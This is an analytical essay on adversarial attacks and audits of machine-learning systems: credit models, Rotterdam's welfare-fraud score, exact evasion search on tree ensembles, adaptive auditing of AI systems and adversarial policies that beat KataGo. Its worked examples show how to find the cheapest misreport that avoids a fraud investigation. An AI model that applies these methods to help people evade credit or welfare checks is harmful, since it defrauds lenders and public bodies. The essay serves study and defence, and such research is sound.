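| Trained on | Unaltered | One-step attack | DeepFool | Random corruption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered data | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.864 |
| One-step attack | 0.901 | 0.980 | 0.894 | 0.858 |
| DeepFool | 0.903 | 0.894 | 0.907 | 0.864 |
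| Random corruption | 0.904 | 0.864 | 0.853 | 0.879 |
| Mixture | 0.903 | 0.979 | 0.917 | 0.875 |

Training on the one-step attack seems to have worked extremely well, since it raised the AUC under that attack from 0.868 to 0.980.

### Why the attack improved the score

The trained transformer's AUC of 0.980 on altered applications is too high to be explained by robustness alone. If the attack had no effect, every altered application would get the same score as the original, and the AUC would be 0.901, as on unaltered data. To exceed that, the model must have learned something from the alteration. Niewzwaag and colleagues acknowledge this, explaining that the gradient attacks shift the manipulable features by a fixed amount and that the model learns to recognise the shift.

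The published results suggest that the adversarial attacks altered only the bad loans. If they had altered the good loans too, recognising the shift would be useless. The transformer trained on unaltered data approved 84.0% of good loans in the clean test, and exactly the same share under the one-step attack, projected gradient descent and DeepFool. An attack that pushes applications towards approval should have raised that share if it had altered the good loans. Random corruption, which does not push applications towards approval, lowered the share to 80.8%. The same pattern holds for all three kinds of model and all six training methods.

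The paper doesn't say outright that the good loans were left unaltered, but this is a strong inference, and it fits the paper's description of attacks that push defaulters towards approval. If it is correct, every altered application in the gradient tests came from a defaulter, so the alteration itself revealed that the applicant had defaulted.

In the small example, a model that recognises the lie could lower the first defaulter's score from 0.8 to 0.1. The good loans then score higher in all six pairs, and the AUC is 1. But suppose the borrower with 0.9 has also rounded up her income, and the model lowers her score to 0.1 as well. She now has the same score as one defaulter and a lower score than the other, so the AUC falls to 4.5/6, or 0.75, which is worse than the 0.83 with no lies. Creditworthy people exaggerate too, especially if they fear refusal, so a lender who used such a model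 could turn away good customers.

The shift may also have been unrealistically large. The study scaled each variable so that its highest value became 1. The highest income in the raw data was about $8.7 million, and the average was about $74,000. The researchers removed implausible values before scaling, but they don't list their thresholds. A shift of 0.1 would have added about $870,000 to an applicant's income if the top income stayed in, or $25,000 if they cut incomes off at $250,000.

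The shifted figures may also be inconsistent with each other. The dataset description in *Lendingclub’s loan default prediction* (Islam, 2023) defines the debt ratio as monthly debt payments divided by self-reported monthly income. An applicant who pays $1,000 a month on her debts and reports an income of $6,000 instead of $5,000 automatically lowers her ratio from 20% to 16.7%. The attacks didn't enforce this relationship, so a model could have learned to detect such mismatches. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (2023), a study of card fraud, avoids the problem by altering the raw entries and recalculating everything that depends on them at each round of training.

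### Whether the attacks targeted the trained models

A second check is whether the attacks were computed on the model being tested. The logistic regression trained on the one-step attack caught 71.0% of defaulters in the clean test and 86.8% under that attack. An attack computed on the model itself could not have produced this increase. A logistic regression is linear apart from a final step that turns the sum into a probability, so a gradient attack on it either moves a defaulter's score towards approval or leaves it unchanged.

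The attack worked as intended on the regression trained on unaltered data, where the share of defaulters caught fell from 75.8% to 65.0%. The researchers therefore probably computed the altered applications once, on that model, and used them to test all the others. If so, the attack was static, and the test is weak evidence of how a new model would handle applicants who adapt to it.

Such an applicant would have an easy time. Against the undefended transformer, the one-step attack raises a defaulter's chance of approval from 24.1% to 34.4%. Against the one trained on that attack, it cuts his chance from 31.6% to 5.6%, so he would do better to tell the truth and take the 31.6%. (The trained model is also more lenient in general, approving 88.6% of good loans instead of 84.0%, which accounts for at least part of the rise from 24.1% to 31.6%.)

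The DeepFool results are more believable. Training on DeepFool raised the transformer's AUC under that attack from 0.856 to 0.907, close to the 0.903 that full immunity would give. Niewzwaag and colleagues think this made the model truly more robust, because DeepFool's changes vary in size and leave no fixed pattern for the model to recognise. They may be right, but here too only the defaulters' data seem to have been altered, and the attack was probably static.

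Training on the gradient attacks gave no protection against random corruption. The transformer trained on the one-step attack scored 0.858, slightly below the undefended one's 0.864. Training on random corruption itself gave 0.879, a gain of 1.5 points over the undefended model. Good loans were also corrupted in that test, so the alteration couldn't reveal the outcome, and this gain may be the most trustworthy in the grid. However, random corruption is the attack an applicant is least likely to use, because half of the random changes would probably hurt her.

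The researchers repeated the experiments on loans from Prosper, another lending marketplace, with only about 3,900 loans in each test set. The neural network trained on the one-step attack again had a higher AUC under attack (0.811) than on unaltered data (0.705). The transformer's AUC under attack rose from 0.643 to 0.712, against 0.699 on unaltered data, so most of that gain could be real recovery. Baviskar (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, used gradient attacks half as strong on credit and fraud data and reported that adversarial training recovered only part of the loss, as expected if the alterations don't reveal the correct answer.

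The 2026 models reached an AUC of 0.90 on the Lending Club data, and nobody has explained how. The models that Simonetto's group trained on Lending Club loans in 2021 had an AUC of 0.72, and those in the Prosper test had about 0.70. Perhaps some feature in the version of the data used in 2026 reveals the outcome, in which case even the clean results would be too optimistic.

Most of these objections do not affect the study's practical advice. It warns that a defence tested only against the attack it was trained on will look better than it is, and its own headline figure is a good example. Its case for training on a mixture of attacks is weaker, because the mixture's best results, 0.979 and 0.917, are also higher than full immunity would give. A better test would alter the application of everyone with a reason to lie, including good borrowers whom the model would refuse, and would recompute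 the attack for each trained model.

### Checking the figures instead of hardening the model

In their 2023 survey *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Edward Raff, Michel Benaroch and Andrew Farris found limited evidence of real attacks on machine learning. Robust models are expensive and usually less accurate, and the three argue that for many organisations the risk doesn't justify these drawbacks, either because an attack is unlikely or because measures outside the model work better. They accept that some systems do need a robust model.

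Lending looks like a good case for their position. The gradient attacks on the Lending Club models changed four numbers. A lender can check income against payslips or tax records. The debt ratio is partly calculated from income, and a credit bureau can normally supply the debts, card balances and credit limits. If the lender takes all four numbers from these sources, an applicant can't carry out the attacks by misreporting, and the model can stay as it is. Lending Club verified some incomes, and its data show which ones, but the 2026 study allowed the attacks to change any applicant's income. The study also recommends verification, though as an addition to adversarial training.

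Partial checks have a limited effect because applicants can lie about whatever is left unchecked. Suppose the invented lender starts checking payslips, which raises the cost of overstating income from 3δ to 20δ. Gaining a point of score now costs 10 through income but still only 2 through debt, so applicants lie about their debts instead. They can close a gap of up to 1/2, so the lender can lower the bar only from 0.67 to 0.5. To lower it much further, the lender has to check debts as well.

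To save money, lenders may prefer to check only some applications. Suppose that a dishonest applicant gains $1,000 from a loan she shouldn't get and loses $5,000 if caught. With a probability q of being checked, lying gains her on average

(1 − q)·1,000 − q·5,000,

which is negative once q is above one in six. But someone who never intends to repay a $10,000 loan gains the full $10,000, and the lender would have to check more than two applications in three to put him off. If he applies under a false name, he may not fear the penalty at all, and only a check on his own application will stop him.

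Using the model to select doubtful applications for checking would cost less, but an applicant who can push her score into the safe range would then avoid the check as well as the refusal. The lender could add random checks, or check everyone whose approval depends on an unverified figure. With a simple scoring rule, the lender can easily identify this second group by replacing unverified entries with the worst plausible values and seeing which approved applicants would fall below the bar.

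Verification also hurts some honest applicants. Someone who is self-employed or paid in cash may have no payslips and could be refused a loan that she would have repaid. A verified figure can also mislead. If an applicant borrows from a relative to clear her card balance the week before she applies, the credit bureau will correctly report a low balance, although she still owes the money.

The argument that attacks are rare is harder to assess in lending than in computer security. A lender who doesn't verify incomes sees only that some borrowers default, and can't tell which of them lied. Few attacks may therefore be recorded because they are rare or because few lenders check for them. Random checks would help even if they deterred nobody, because they would let the lender estimate how many applicants misreport and by how much.

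Raff and his colleagues' approach works least well for lenders who use unconventional data, such as a person's mobile phone use or online behaviour, to score people with no credit history. No register holds the true values, and an applicant who learns what raises the score can often produce it easily. Such a lender can drop the feature, accept the risk, or try to make the model robust. On the present evidence, a lender that chooses the last option would have to test it on its own model with attacks built for that model.

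## Public-sector risk scores: what an audit with full access can find

A lender can test how its model behaves under attack by running the attacks itself. Outsiders seldom can, and when a public authority does the scoring, the outsiders include everyone who gets a score. Rotterdam's welfare-fraud score is an exception, because the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED obtained the model and most of its training data. Their analysis, published in March 2023, examined whether the score discriminated against certain groups, but not whether anyone could attack it. An auditor could use the same files to measure how easily a small change to someone's data could alter the decision.

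### The Rotterdam score

Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people and investigates some of them every year. From 2017 to 2021, it used a model to help choose whom to investigate. The consultancy Accenture built the first version, and the city took over development in 2018. The model used 315 inputs per person, including age, gender, language skills and the opinions of caseworkers, to produce a risk score between 0 and 1. Officials ranked all recipients by score, and those in the top 10% could expect an investigation. The city selected an average of about 1,000 people a year. Some only had to show bank statements, but investigators visited others at home, where they went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes.

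The model is a set of 500 boosted decision trees, a type of model also common in malware detection. Each tree applies up to nine yes-or-no tests to a person's data and outputs a number. The model adds up the 500 numbers and scales the total to get the score.

The training data covered 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated. About half of them had broken a rule, compared with 21% of people checked at random. The data did not distinguish deliberate fraud from honest mistakes on a form. By the city's own evaluation, the model was 50% better at finding violations than random selection. If that means 50% above the 21% rate, about 31 of every 100 people it selected would have broken a rule, and the other 69 would have been investigated despite breaking none. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the city's figures for the reporters, called the model "essentially random guessing".

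### What the reporters received

The reporters contacted dozens of cities. Only Rotterdam gave them this much access, and it took nearly two years. In response to their first request, the city released the model's training code, the list of inputs, internal evaluations and a handbook for its data scientists. It released the model file much later, when it faced possible court action under freedom-of-information law.

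The city refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and instead sent a web page with charts of each input. The page's source code contained the rows of training data, without names or postcodes. The city later confirmed that it had released them by accident. Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, notes that most municipalities are less forthcoming. The rows did not show who had broken the rules, and the city declined to supply that information. The reporters could therefore measure which people the model scored as high risk, but not whether it was wrong more often about some groups than others.

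### What-if changes to 12,707 people

The reporters ran two kinds of test. First, they compared actual groups in the data, such as men and women, by counting how many in each group scored in the top 10%, which they treated as high risk. A difference between groups could have another cause, for example if the women happened to be younger. So they also made two copies of the dataset, changed everyone to a man in one and to a woman in the other, left all other entries alone, and scored both.

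Parents were about 1.7 times as common in the high-risk group as in the data overall. When the reporters gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, the factor fell to 1.09, so most of the difference came from characteristics that go along with having children. Women's average score was 0.01 higher than men's in the actual data, but almost 0.02 higher when only gender differed, and women were then 1.25 times as likely as men to be above the line. Language had a larger effect, as people were 2.22 times as likely to be above the line with every language entry set to poor Dutch as with every entry set to good Dutch.

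Combinations of characteristics mattered more than any single one. *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), republished by the Pulitzer Center, starts with a typical 30-year-old man ranked 16,815th out of 30,000. Higher numbers mean more suspicion, and investigations begin at about 27,000. The reporters then changed his profile step by step into that of a struggling single mother.

| Change | Places moved | New rank |
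| --- | --- | --- |
| Female | 4,542 | 21,357 |
| Two children | 2,134 | 23,491 |
| Single after a long relationship | 3,267 | 26,758 |
| Trouble paying bills | 1,959 | 28,717 |

No single change would have put her over the cutoff, and the first three together leave her just below it. The effect of each change also depends on the order in which they are made, because a decision tree may apply different conditions to women and men. Changing one input at a time would therefore have missed much of the problem, as it did for the hypothetical lender that tested income and debt separately.

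The reporters acknowledge that some of their altered profiles describe people who could hardly exist, such as someone over 60 with a small child. Attacks on credit models have the same defect when they ignore the links between entries. The reporters repeated the tests on artificial data and got mostly similar results. Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had led it to similar conclusions.

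### The smallest change that flips a tree model

An auditor testing robustness would first ask who might want to change a score and what they could change. A recipient with something to hide might leave a roommate off a form. A caseworker with a grudge could write a remark in an empty comment field. The model records any comment as 1 and a blank as 0, so even praise could alter the score. The auditor needs to know the smallest change that would move a person across the decision threshold, and can compute it exactly for tree models.

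Suppose a city scores people with two decision trees and investigates anyone who gets 5 points or more. The trees use the number of roommates a person declares and the number of emails they sent to the city last year.

- Tree 1 gives 2 points to anyone who sent 4 or more emails. Of the others, those with at least 2 roommates get 4 points and the rest get 1.
- Tree 2 gives 3 points to anyone with 3 or more roommates. Of the others, those who sent fewer than 10 emails get 2 points and the rest get 0.

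A man with 3 roommates who sent 2 emails scores 4 + 3 = 7. This example counts each extra email as 1 unit of effort and each concealed roommate as 5, because he might be caught. Each tree has three end points, or leaves, so there are nine possible pairs with one leaf from each tree. Three pairs are impossible, for instance because they require both fewer than 4 emails and at least 10. The table lists the other six.

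| Emails | Roommates declared | Points | Investigated? | Cost to him |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 3 | 3 or more | 4 + 3 = 7 | Yes | 0 |
| 0 to 3 | 2 | 4 + 2 = 6 | Yes | 5 |
| 0 to 3 | 0 or 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | No | 10 |
| 4 or more | 3 or more | 2 + 3 = 5 | Yes | 2 |
| 4 to 9 | 0 to 2 | 2 + 2 = 4 | No | 7 |
| 10 or more | 0 to 2 | 2 + 0 = 2 | No | 13 |

His lowest-cost option is to send two more emails and conceal one roommate, for a total cost of 7. The score is constant within each row, so the auditor has nothing more to search. But the answer depends on how the auditor measures cost. If the aim is to change as few entries as possible, concealing two roommates is better, because the number of emails stays the same.

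The table also provides a certificate. If the city checks roommates against its address register, the man can only move between the first and fourth rows, and he faces an investigation in both, however many emails he sends.

This method becomes impractical for a model of realistic size. A tree with nine questions has ten leaves, so 500 such trees have up to 10^500 combinations of leaves, though most may require contradictory answers. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) proved in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* that the general problem is NP-complete, as it is for neural networks, but also showed how to solve many practical cases. They translate the trees into a mixed-integer linear program, which is a set of linear conditions on variables, some of which must be 0 or 1.

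Every question gets a variable that is 1 if the answer is yes. In the example, let p be 1 if the man sent fewer than 4 emails and q be 1 if he sent fewer than 10. Anyone who sent fewer than 4 also sent fewer than 10, so p ≤ q. Every leaf gets a variable too, a₁ to a₃ for the first tree and b₁ to b₃ for the second. Exactly one leaf per tree must be 1, and it has to agree with the answers to the questions. The man escapes investigation if

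4a₁ + 1a₂ + 2a₃ + 3b₁ + 2b₂ + 0b₃ ≤ 4.

The cost of the emails is 2(1 − p) + 6(1 − q), which comes to 0, 2 or 8, as in the table. Roommates are handled the same way. A standard solver then minimises the total cost, discarding groups of combinations once it can show that none beats the best solution so far. If it finds that no combination meets the conditions, no adversarial example exists within the permitted changes, as *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) points out.

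Kantchelian and colleagues tested the method on models that tell handwritten twos from sixes. Boosted trees and random forests misclassified at most 0.25% of the test images, about as few as the best other models. But flipping their classification of an image took a smaller change than it did for any of those models, by every measure of size the researchers used.

The researchers then trained boosted trees on more than 11 million adversarial examples, each with at most 28 altered pixels. Fooling the retrained model required altering more pixels than fooling any other model in the comparison. But it was easier to fool than the original by two other measures, the total change in pixel values and the largest change to any one pixel. It was also much harder to audit. The solver had not finished after a day, so the researchers could report only the best attack found within an hour, which does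 not rule out a better one.

Later verifiers are faster. One, described in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), links two leaves from different trees if one input can reach both. If a set has one leaf from each tree and every pair is linked, some input reaches them all. When the exact answer would take too long, the method gives a lower limit on the smallest input change that would alter the model's decision. Any change below that limit is certified not to alter the decision.

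Exact search can handle models not much smaller than Rotterdam's. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) applied it to detectors of network attacks, including one with 300 boosted trees. The attacker could alter 42 features and roughly double a typical one. The solver proved that both the boosted trees and a random forest would still detect at least 99.8% of the tested attack records. With changes of up to about five times, it proved this for 99.3% of records with the boosted trees and 98.8% with the forest. Over all runs, the solver found 55 successful evasions and left 49 cases undecided.

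Zaro also retrained the detectors, leaving out one family of attacks each time, and tested them on that family. On average, the random forest detected 76.2% of the left-out attacks and the boosted trees only 40.2%. The certificates cover altered versions of attacks the detector was trained on, and don't show how well it will handle new ones. A fraud score could likewise miss a new way of cheating.

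A city can also choose a model that is easier to audit. For a later welfare model, Amsterdam used what Lighthouse Reports describes as an explainable boosting machine with 15 features. This type of model adds up a separate curve for each feature, sometimes with extra terms for pairs of features, so an auditor can largely read off how far a change in one entry would move the score.

### How much access an auditor needs

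Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an audit needs more than queries. They write mainly about large general-purpose models, but most of their argument applies to any decision system. Queries can miss failures that nobody thought to look for, and an owner who wants to pass the audit can mislead an auditor who has only queries or the owner's explanations. With access to the model's internals, the auditor can run stronger attacks, study why the model fails, and retrain it slightly to check for hidden dangerous abilities. Casper and colleagues also recommend "outside-the-box" access to the code, data, documents and results of internal tests.

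The Rotterdam case shows what each kind of access can contribute.

| Access | What it revealed, or could have revealed |
| --- | --- |
| Queries only | How the score changes with gender, language and other characteristics |
| Model file | The smallest change that moves a given person across the line, which the reporters did not compute |
| Data, code and documents | Too few young people in the data; good and bad comments treated alike; a test for bias in the code that the city never ran |

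With enough queries and realistic data, the reporters could have run all their what-if tests without seeing the model's decision trees. Queries would also have shown that the model gave young people higher risk scores, but only the training data showed how little evidence there was for this. People under 27 make up about 7% of recipients, so the data should have included around 880 of them, but it included 52. Age was nevertheless the most important input. The case therefore supports the argument for outside-the-box access most strongly. The argument for white-box access rests on attacks and exact searches that the reporters had no reason to run.

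Owners of models object that full access exposes trade secrets, costs too much and creates security risks. Casper's group answers the objections about secrecy and security with technical, physical and legal safeguards. Auditors can run computations on the model through an interface without downloading it, or work on the owner's premises, and a contract can require them to keep what they learn confidential. These safeguards matter most for a large language model, because a leaked copy might be worth a lot of money or help criminals. With a welfare score, the main danger is to the privacy of the people in the data. Rotterdam tried to protect them by sending charts instead of data, but still leaked the data. Giving access to the data in a supervised room with no internet connection would probably have been safer.

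Cost is a better objection. Somebody has to prepare the documents, answer the auditor's questions and pay for the work, and a small city may use many systems. It would make sense to demand full access only where a wrong decision does serious harm, such as an unjustified fraud investigation.

### Disclosure and gaming

Public authorities also worry that people will game a score once they know how it works. The risk is real for inputs that people can change or misreport, as loan applicants can. One of Rotterdam's inputs was the number of times a person had emailed the city. If the city published how this affected the score, welfare recipients could email more or less often to change their scores.

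The argument doesn't apply to age or gender, which people can't easily misreport to an authority that holds the records. These are among the inputs the public most needs to know about, because using them may be discriminatory. A city could publish its list of inputs and how often it flags each group, while keeping the exact thresholds secret.

An authority can give an auditor confidential access and publish only the conclusions. This worked to some extent in Rotterdam. In 2021, according to the Pulitzer Center, auditors with government backing found that citizens could not tell whether the model had flagged them and that some of its data could lead to biased results. The city then stopped using the model. A public audit office had also warned that using fluency in Dutch as an input could lead to discrimination. But confidential audits require the public to trust the auditor, and the people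 the city had investigated still could not find out what had counted against them, though the reporters' analysis gave them at least a general answer.

Keeping an input secret also protects it poorly if people can easily change it, because they may discover its effect by trial and error or hear about it from a caseworker. If an auditor finds that a few emails can move someone across the cutoff, the city should drop the input instead of hiding it.

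### Audits that change course as they go

Exact search needs a model with a suitable structure and a list of permitted changes. For a system that writes text, an auditor usually has neither, and an expert may have to judge every answer. Auditors of such systems often test only 10 to 50 cases and choose each one based on earlier results. This is a sensible way to look for failures, but it violates the assumptions of standard statistical tests. An auditor who checks for significance after every case and stops once it appears will eventually find it, even if the system is fine.

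*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) proposes an audit method that tests two opposing hypotheses. The model's hypothesis is that the system meets a required accuracy in every group that makes up at least a given share of cases, such as 5%. The auditor's hypothesis is that, within m cases, their strategy will settle on groups where accuracy is too low. The system fails if there is evidence against the model's hypothesis, and passes this particular audit if there is evidence against the auditor's.

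The evidence takes the form of a bet. Suppose that the required accuracy is 85% and the auditor suspects that the system manages only 60% on some group. The auditor starts with 1 unit of money and stakes all of it on each case. A wrong answer from the system multiplies the money by 0.40/0.15, or about 2.67, which is how much likelier an error is at 60% accuracy than at 85%. A right answer multiplies it by 0.60/0.85, or about 0.71. If the true accuracy is exactly 85%, the average multiplier is

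0.85·(0.60/0.85) + 0.15·(0.40/0.15) = 0.60 + 0.40 = 1,

so the auditor can't expect to gain. If the accuracy is higher, the auditor loses on average. The chance of ever turning 1 unit into 20 is therefore at most one in twenty, whatever cases the auditor picks and whenever they stop. "Anytime-valid" refers to this guarantee. An auditor who has reached 20 units can declare a failure with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm. Five wrong answers in ten cases would be enough, as they bring the total to about 23.6.

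The auditor's hypothesis takes longer to test, because after 20 cases without a failure, nobody can tell whether the auditor would have found one at the 30th. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can do better than chance before the m-th case, so the second bet, that the system is doing better than required, starts only then. A larger m makes the audit more demanding.

The first experiment used 448 science questions and a simulated system that did badly in chemistry. The auditor was a program that could label up to 250 answers and used each label to decide where to look next. It found the failure much more often than auditors that followed a fixed plan, such as sampling evenly across subjects. An auditor that knew about the problem in advance needed 15 to 25 cases. When the system had no failure, none of the methods reported one.

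The second experiment used real errors by a language model that extracts patients' social circumstances, such as housing problems, from hospital notes. The model agreed with human experts in 88% of 2,268 comparisons, but in only 58% of those in the worst of the 28 categories. When the required accuracy was 83%, the adaptive program learned to focus on the weak categories and needed fewer cases than the fixed plans to show that the system fell short.

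The auditors with fixed plans often passed systems that did have a failure. These passes were statistically correct, since they meant only that the strategy used had found nothing, but a reader could easily take them as proof of robustness. Zhou and colleagues show that a pass supports a general claim only if the auditor's strategy is certain to eventually find a failure if one exists. They warn against making such claims after a weak audit.

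The adaptive method is also unsuited to rare failures that an attacker can trigger at will. A set of adversarial examples that makes up a millionth of all inputs would not count as a failing group, although an attacker might aim for it every time. Exact search can find such a set in a tree model. The adaptive method would be more useful for testing whether the score is wrong more often for some groups, which the reporters in Rotterdam couldn't determine. People under 27, about 7% of recipients, would be a large enough group to test. But the auditor would need to know who had actually broken the rules, and the city withheld that information.

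### What an audit must specify, and what software can do

Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, collected requirements for robustness audits from 74 publications and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. The final list has 44 requirements. The practitioners agreed with most of them, with 81.2% of ratings positive, and added one on components from outside suppliers. Nobody has yet tested whether audits that follow the list find more faults.

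Owotogbe and colleagues write that a claim of robustness must at least name the system or component, the behaviour it must maintain, the acceptable level of that behaviour, and the conditions. "The fraud score is robust" names only the system. An auditor could test the claim that, for at least 99% of recipients below the line, no single comment by a caseworker moves them above it. That test would not show how misreported roommates affect the score.

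Audit results also go out of date. Rotterdam retrained its model every year, and only 70% of the inputs were the same in the 2017–2018 and 2020–2021 versions. An audit of one version would have needed repeating for the next.

Automation could make repeated audits affordable. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026) gave AI agents a medical prediction model, patient data and a written audit plan. The agents had to write their own code for four tests, combine the results into one score and file a report, using at most 40 commands. The tests were a one-step gradient attack, a search for the decision boundary, a check of the accuracy of the predicted probabilities, and a check of whether an outsider could tell whose records the model was trained on.

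| Agent's model | Audits completed correctly | Total cost of 18 runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 18 of 18 | $8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 of 18 | $12 |
| GPT-4o | 11 of 18 | $27 |

GPT-4o's failures included stopping before it wrote the report, submitting an empty file and getting the final weighted sum wrong. Newer models would presumably make fewer such mistakes. The two better agents cost less than a dollar per run, so expense is no reason to skip routine tests.

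The agents showed that they can follow a detailed plan, which is the easier part of an audit. The plan and its weighting of the four results come from another paper by Eniolade that had not been peer reviewed. Its gradient attack takes a single step, and single-step attacks have made some image classifiers look far more robust than they were. If a test is weak, the score will be too favourable even when an agent carries it out perfectly. The study did not require the agents to choose a threat model, adapt an attack to a defence, or notice something odd in the documents, such as a comment field that treats praise and criticism alike. In Rotterdam, getting access took far longer than such an audit would, and an agent could have done little to speed that up.

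### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It explicitly covers adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to these inputs and to attacks on the training data. The article sets no minimum level of robust accuracy and does not specify which attacks to test. Owotogbe and colleagues note that providers that breach their duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides how far such fines apply to its public authorities.

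These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed them. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from August 2, 2028 to those built into regulated products such as machinery. The first group includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits, so it would probably include a score like Rotterdam's. A city that develops its own system counts as the provider and has to meet the requirements itself.

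The Act does not generally require an outside audit for such a system, because the provider can carry out the assessment itself. But the authorities that enforce the Act can demand the documents and training data, and can see the source code if this is necessary and other checks have proved insufficient. They must keep what they learn confidential. This confidential access resembles the answer to the gaming objection, but it depends on the authorities having the staff and the will to use their powers.

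Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits, starting in 2028, of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. It goes further than the EU's rules for high-risk systems in requiring regular audits, but it would not cover a city's welfare risk score.

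## Go programs: three defences tried on one superhuman system

A welfare score is hard to secure partly because people disagree about which decisions are right, and partly because nobody can list everything a person might do to change their data. The board game Go has neither problem. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. An attacker can only place a stone on an empty point or pass, so on the usual 19 by 19 board they have at most 362 options per turn.

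Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, expected Go to favour the defender, partly because the best programs play far better than any human and partly because every game is already a contest against an opponent trying to win. Better play should therefore bring better resistance to attack, without the trade-off seen in image classifiers between robustness and accuracy on unaltered images. They tested three defences on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program at the time, and newly trained attackers defeated all three.

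### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network gives a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The search starts from the position on the board, follows moves that look promising until it reaches a position it hasn't examined, and has the network evaluate that position. Each run counts as one visit, and its result updates the estimates for the moves that led there. More visits make KataGo stronger but slower. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits per move is already much stronger than the best humans. Ten million visits would take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

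The network learns from games that KataGo plays against itself (self-play) to predict which moves the search will favour and who will win. The improved network makes the search better, which produces better games to learn from.

Search can correct a mistake by the network only if it reaches positions where the mistake becomes visible. Suppose an attacker needs three particular moves to capture a group of stones, and the network gives each of them a probability of 5%. If the search divided its visits according to these probabilities, one visit in 8,000 would follow the whole sequence. KataGo would probably miss the danger with 4,096 visits, but about eight visits out of 65,536 would reach it. If the capture took five such moves, only one visit in 3.2 million would follow them all, so even 65,536 visits would almost certainly be too few. The real search shifts its visits as results come in,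 but it also needs many visits to find a sequence to which the network gives a low probability.

### An attacker that loses to amateurs

Wang and colleagues trained other Go programs to attack KataGo. The attackers could make only legal moves. During training, they could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights or gradients. Each attacker played a fixed copy of KataGo many times and learned only from its own side of the games. It used KataGo's network in its search to predict KataGo's replies. It began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

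The first attacker exploited passing. A game ends when both players pass, and under the rules used for computer Go, an area doesn't count for a player if enemy stones remain in it. The attacker left a few hopeless stones in areas that KataGo could easily have cleared. KataGo passed without clearing them, and the attacker then passed too and won on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo.

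The researchers stopped this attack with a hand-written rule that lets KataGo pass only when all its remaining legal moves are inside territory that it would keep even if it never made another move there. The attacker then lost all 1,000 games. The rule weakened KataGo only slightly. KataGo with the rule won 461 of 1,000 games against KataGo without it when both used 2,048 visits.

They then trained another attacker against the version with the rule, and it found a more serious weakness. In Go, a group of connected stones stays on the board as long as at least one neighbouring point is empty. The new attacker builds a small group, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, and then surrounds that ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, as an amateur would, but the network rates the ring as safe and KataGo plays elsewhere. The attacker then fills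 the last empty point next to the ring and captures all of it. For most of the game, the network puts KataGo's chance of winning above 99%, and this estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

The attacker won 97% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits and 72% of 50 games against KataGo with ten million visits. Yet it loses to amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the method from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, which would make a professional practically certain to win.

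A simple rule worked against the passing attack because it restricts a single move, and a program can calculate exactly when that move is safe. Neither research team proposed a similar rule for rings, probably because no similar calculation exists. A ring is not a mistake in itself, so KataGo can't defend itself by never making one. The danger to a ring depends on how many empty points surround each group involved, the shape of the group inside, and fights elsewhere on the board. These factors combine in too many ways to list, and a rule that handled them all would have to work out who wins each fight, which is where KataGo fails. On their website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers also contrast the ring attack with the passing attack, which was much easier to defend against.

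### Training on hand-made positions

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 with a form of adversarial training. For images, this means training on altered pixels, but KataGo had to learn to resist a strategy that unfolds over many moves. Wu therefore set up board positions in which a ring attack was under way and had KataGo play against itself from there. At first, 0.08% of its training games began this way, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as players found other kinds of ring.

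By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the defended networks, it won 47% of games against KataGo using 4,096 visits per move, still by capturing rings of stones.

Tseng and colleagues repeated the test on later versions. A retrained attacker won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. Another attacker exploited a weakness unrelated to rings. In this "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones, apparently expecting to capture one back. That capture would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid, so the attacker can revive a seemingly dead group. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network's input includes a list of the moves this rule forbids. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits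 but far fewer when KataGo searched much more.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attackers to KataGo's training. Against the network of May 2024, the ring attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker's at 512 visits dropped from 91% to zero. The researchers trained another attacker, which draws KataGo into making a larger, more oblong ring. It won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

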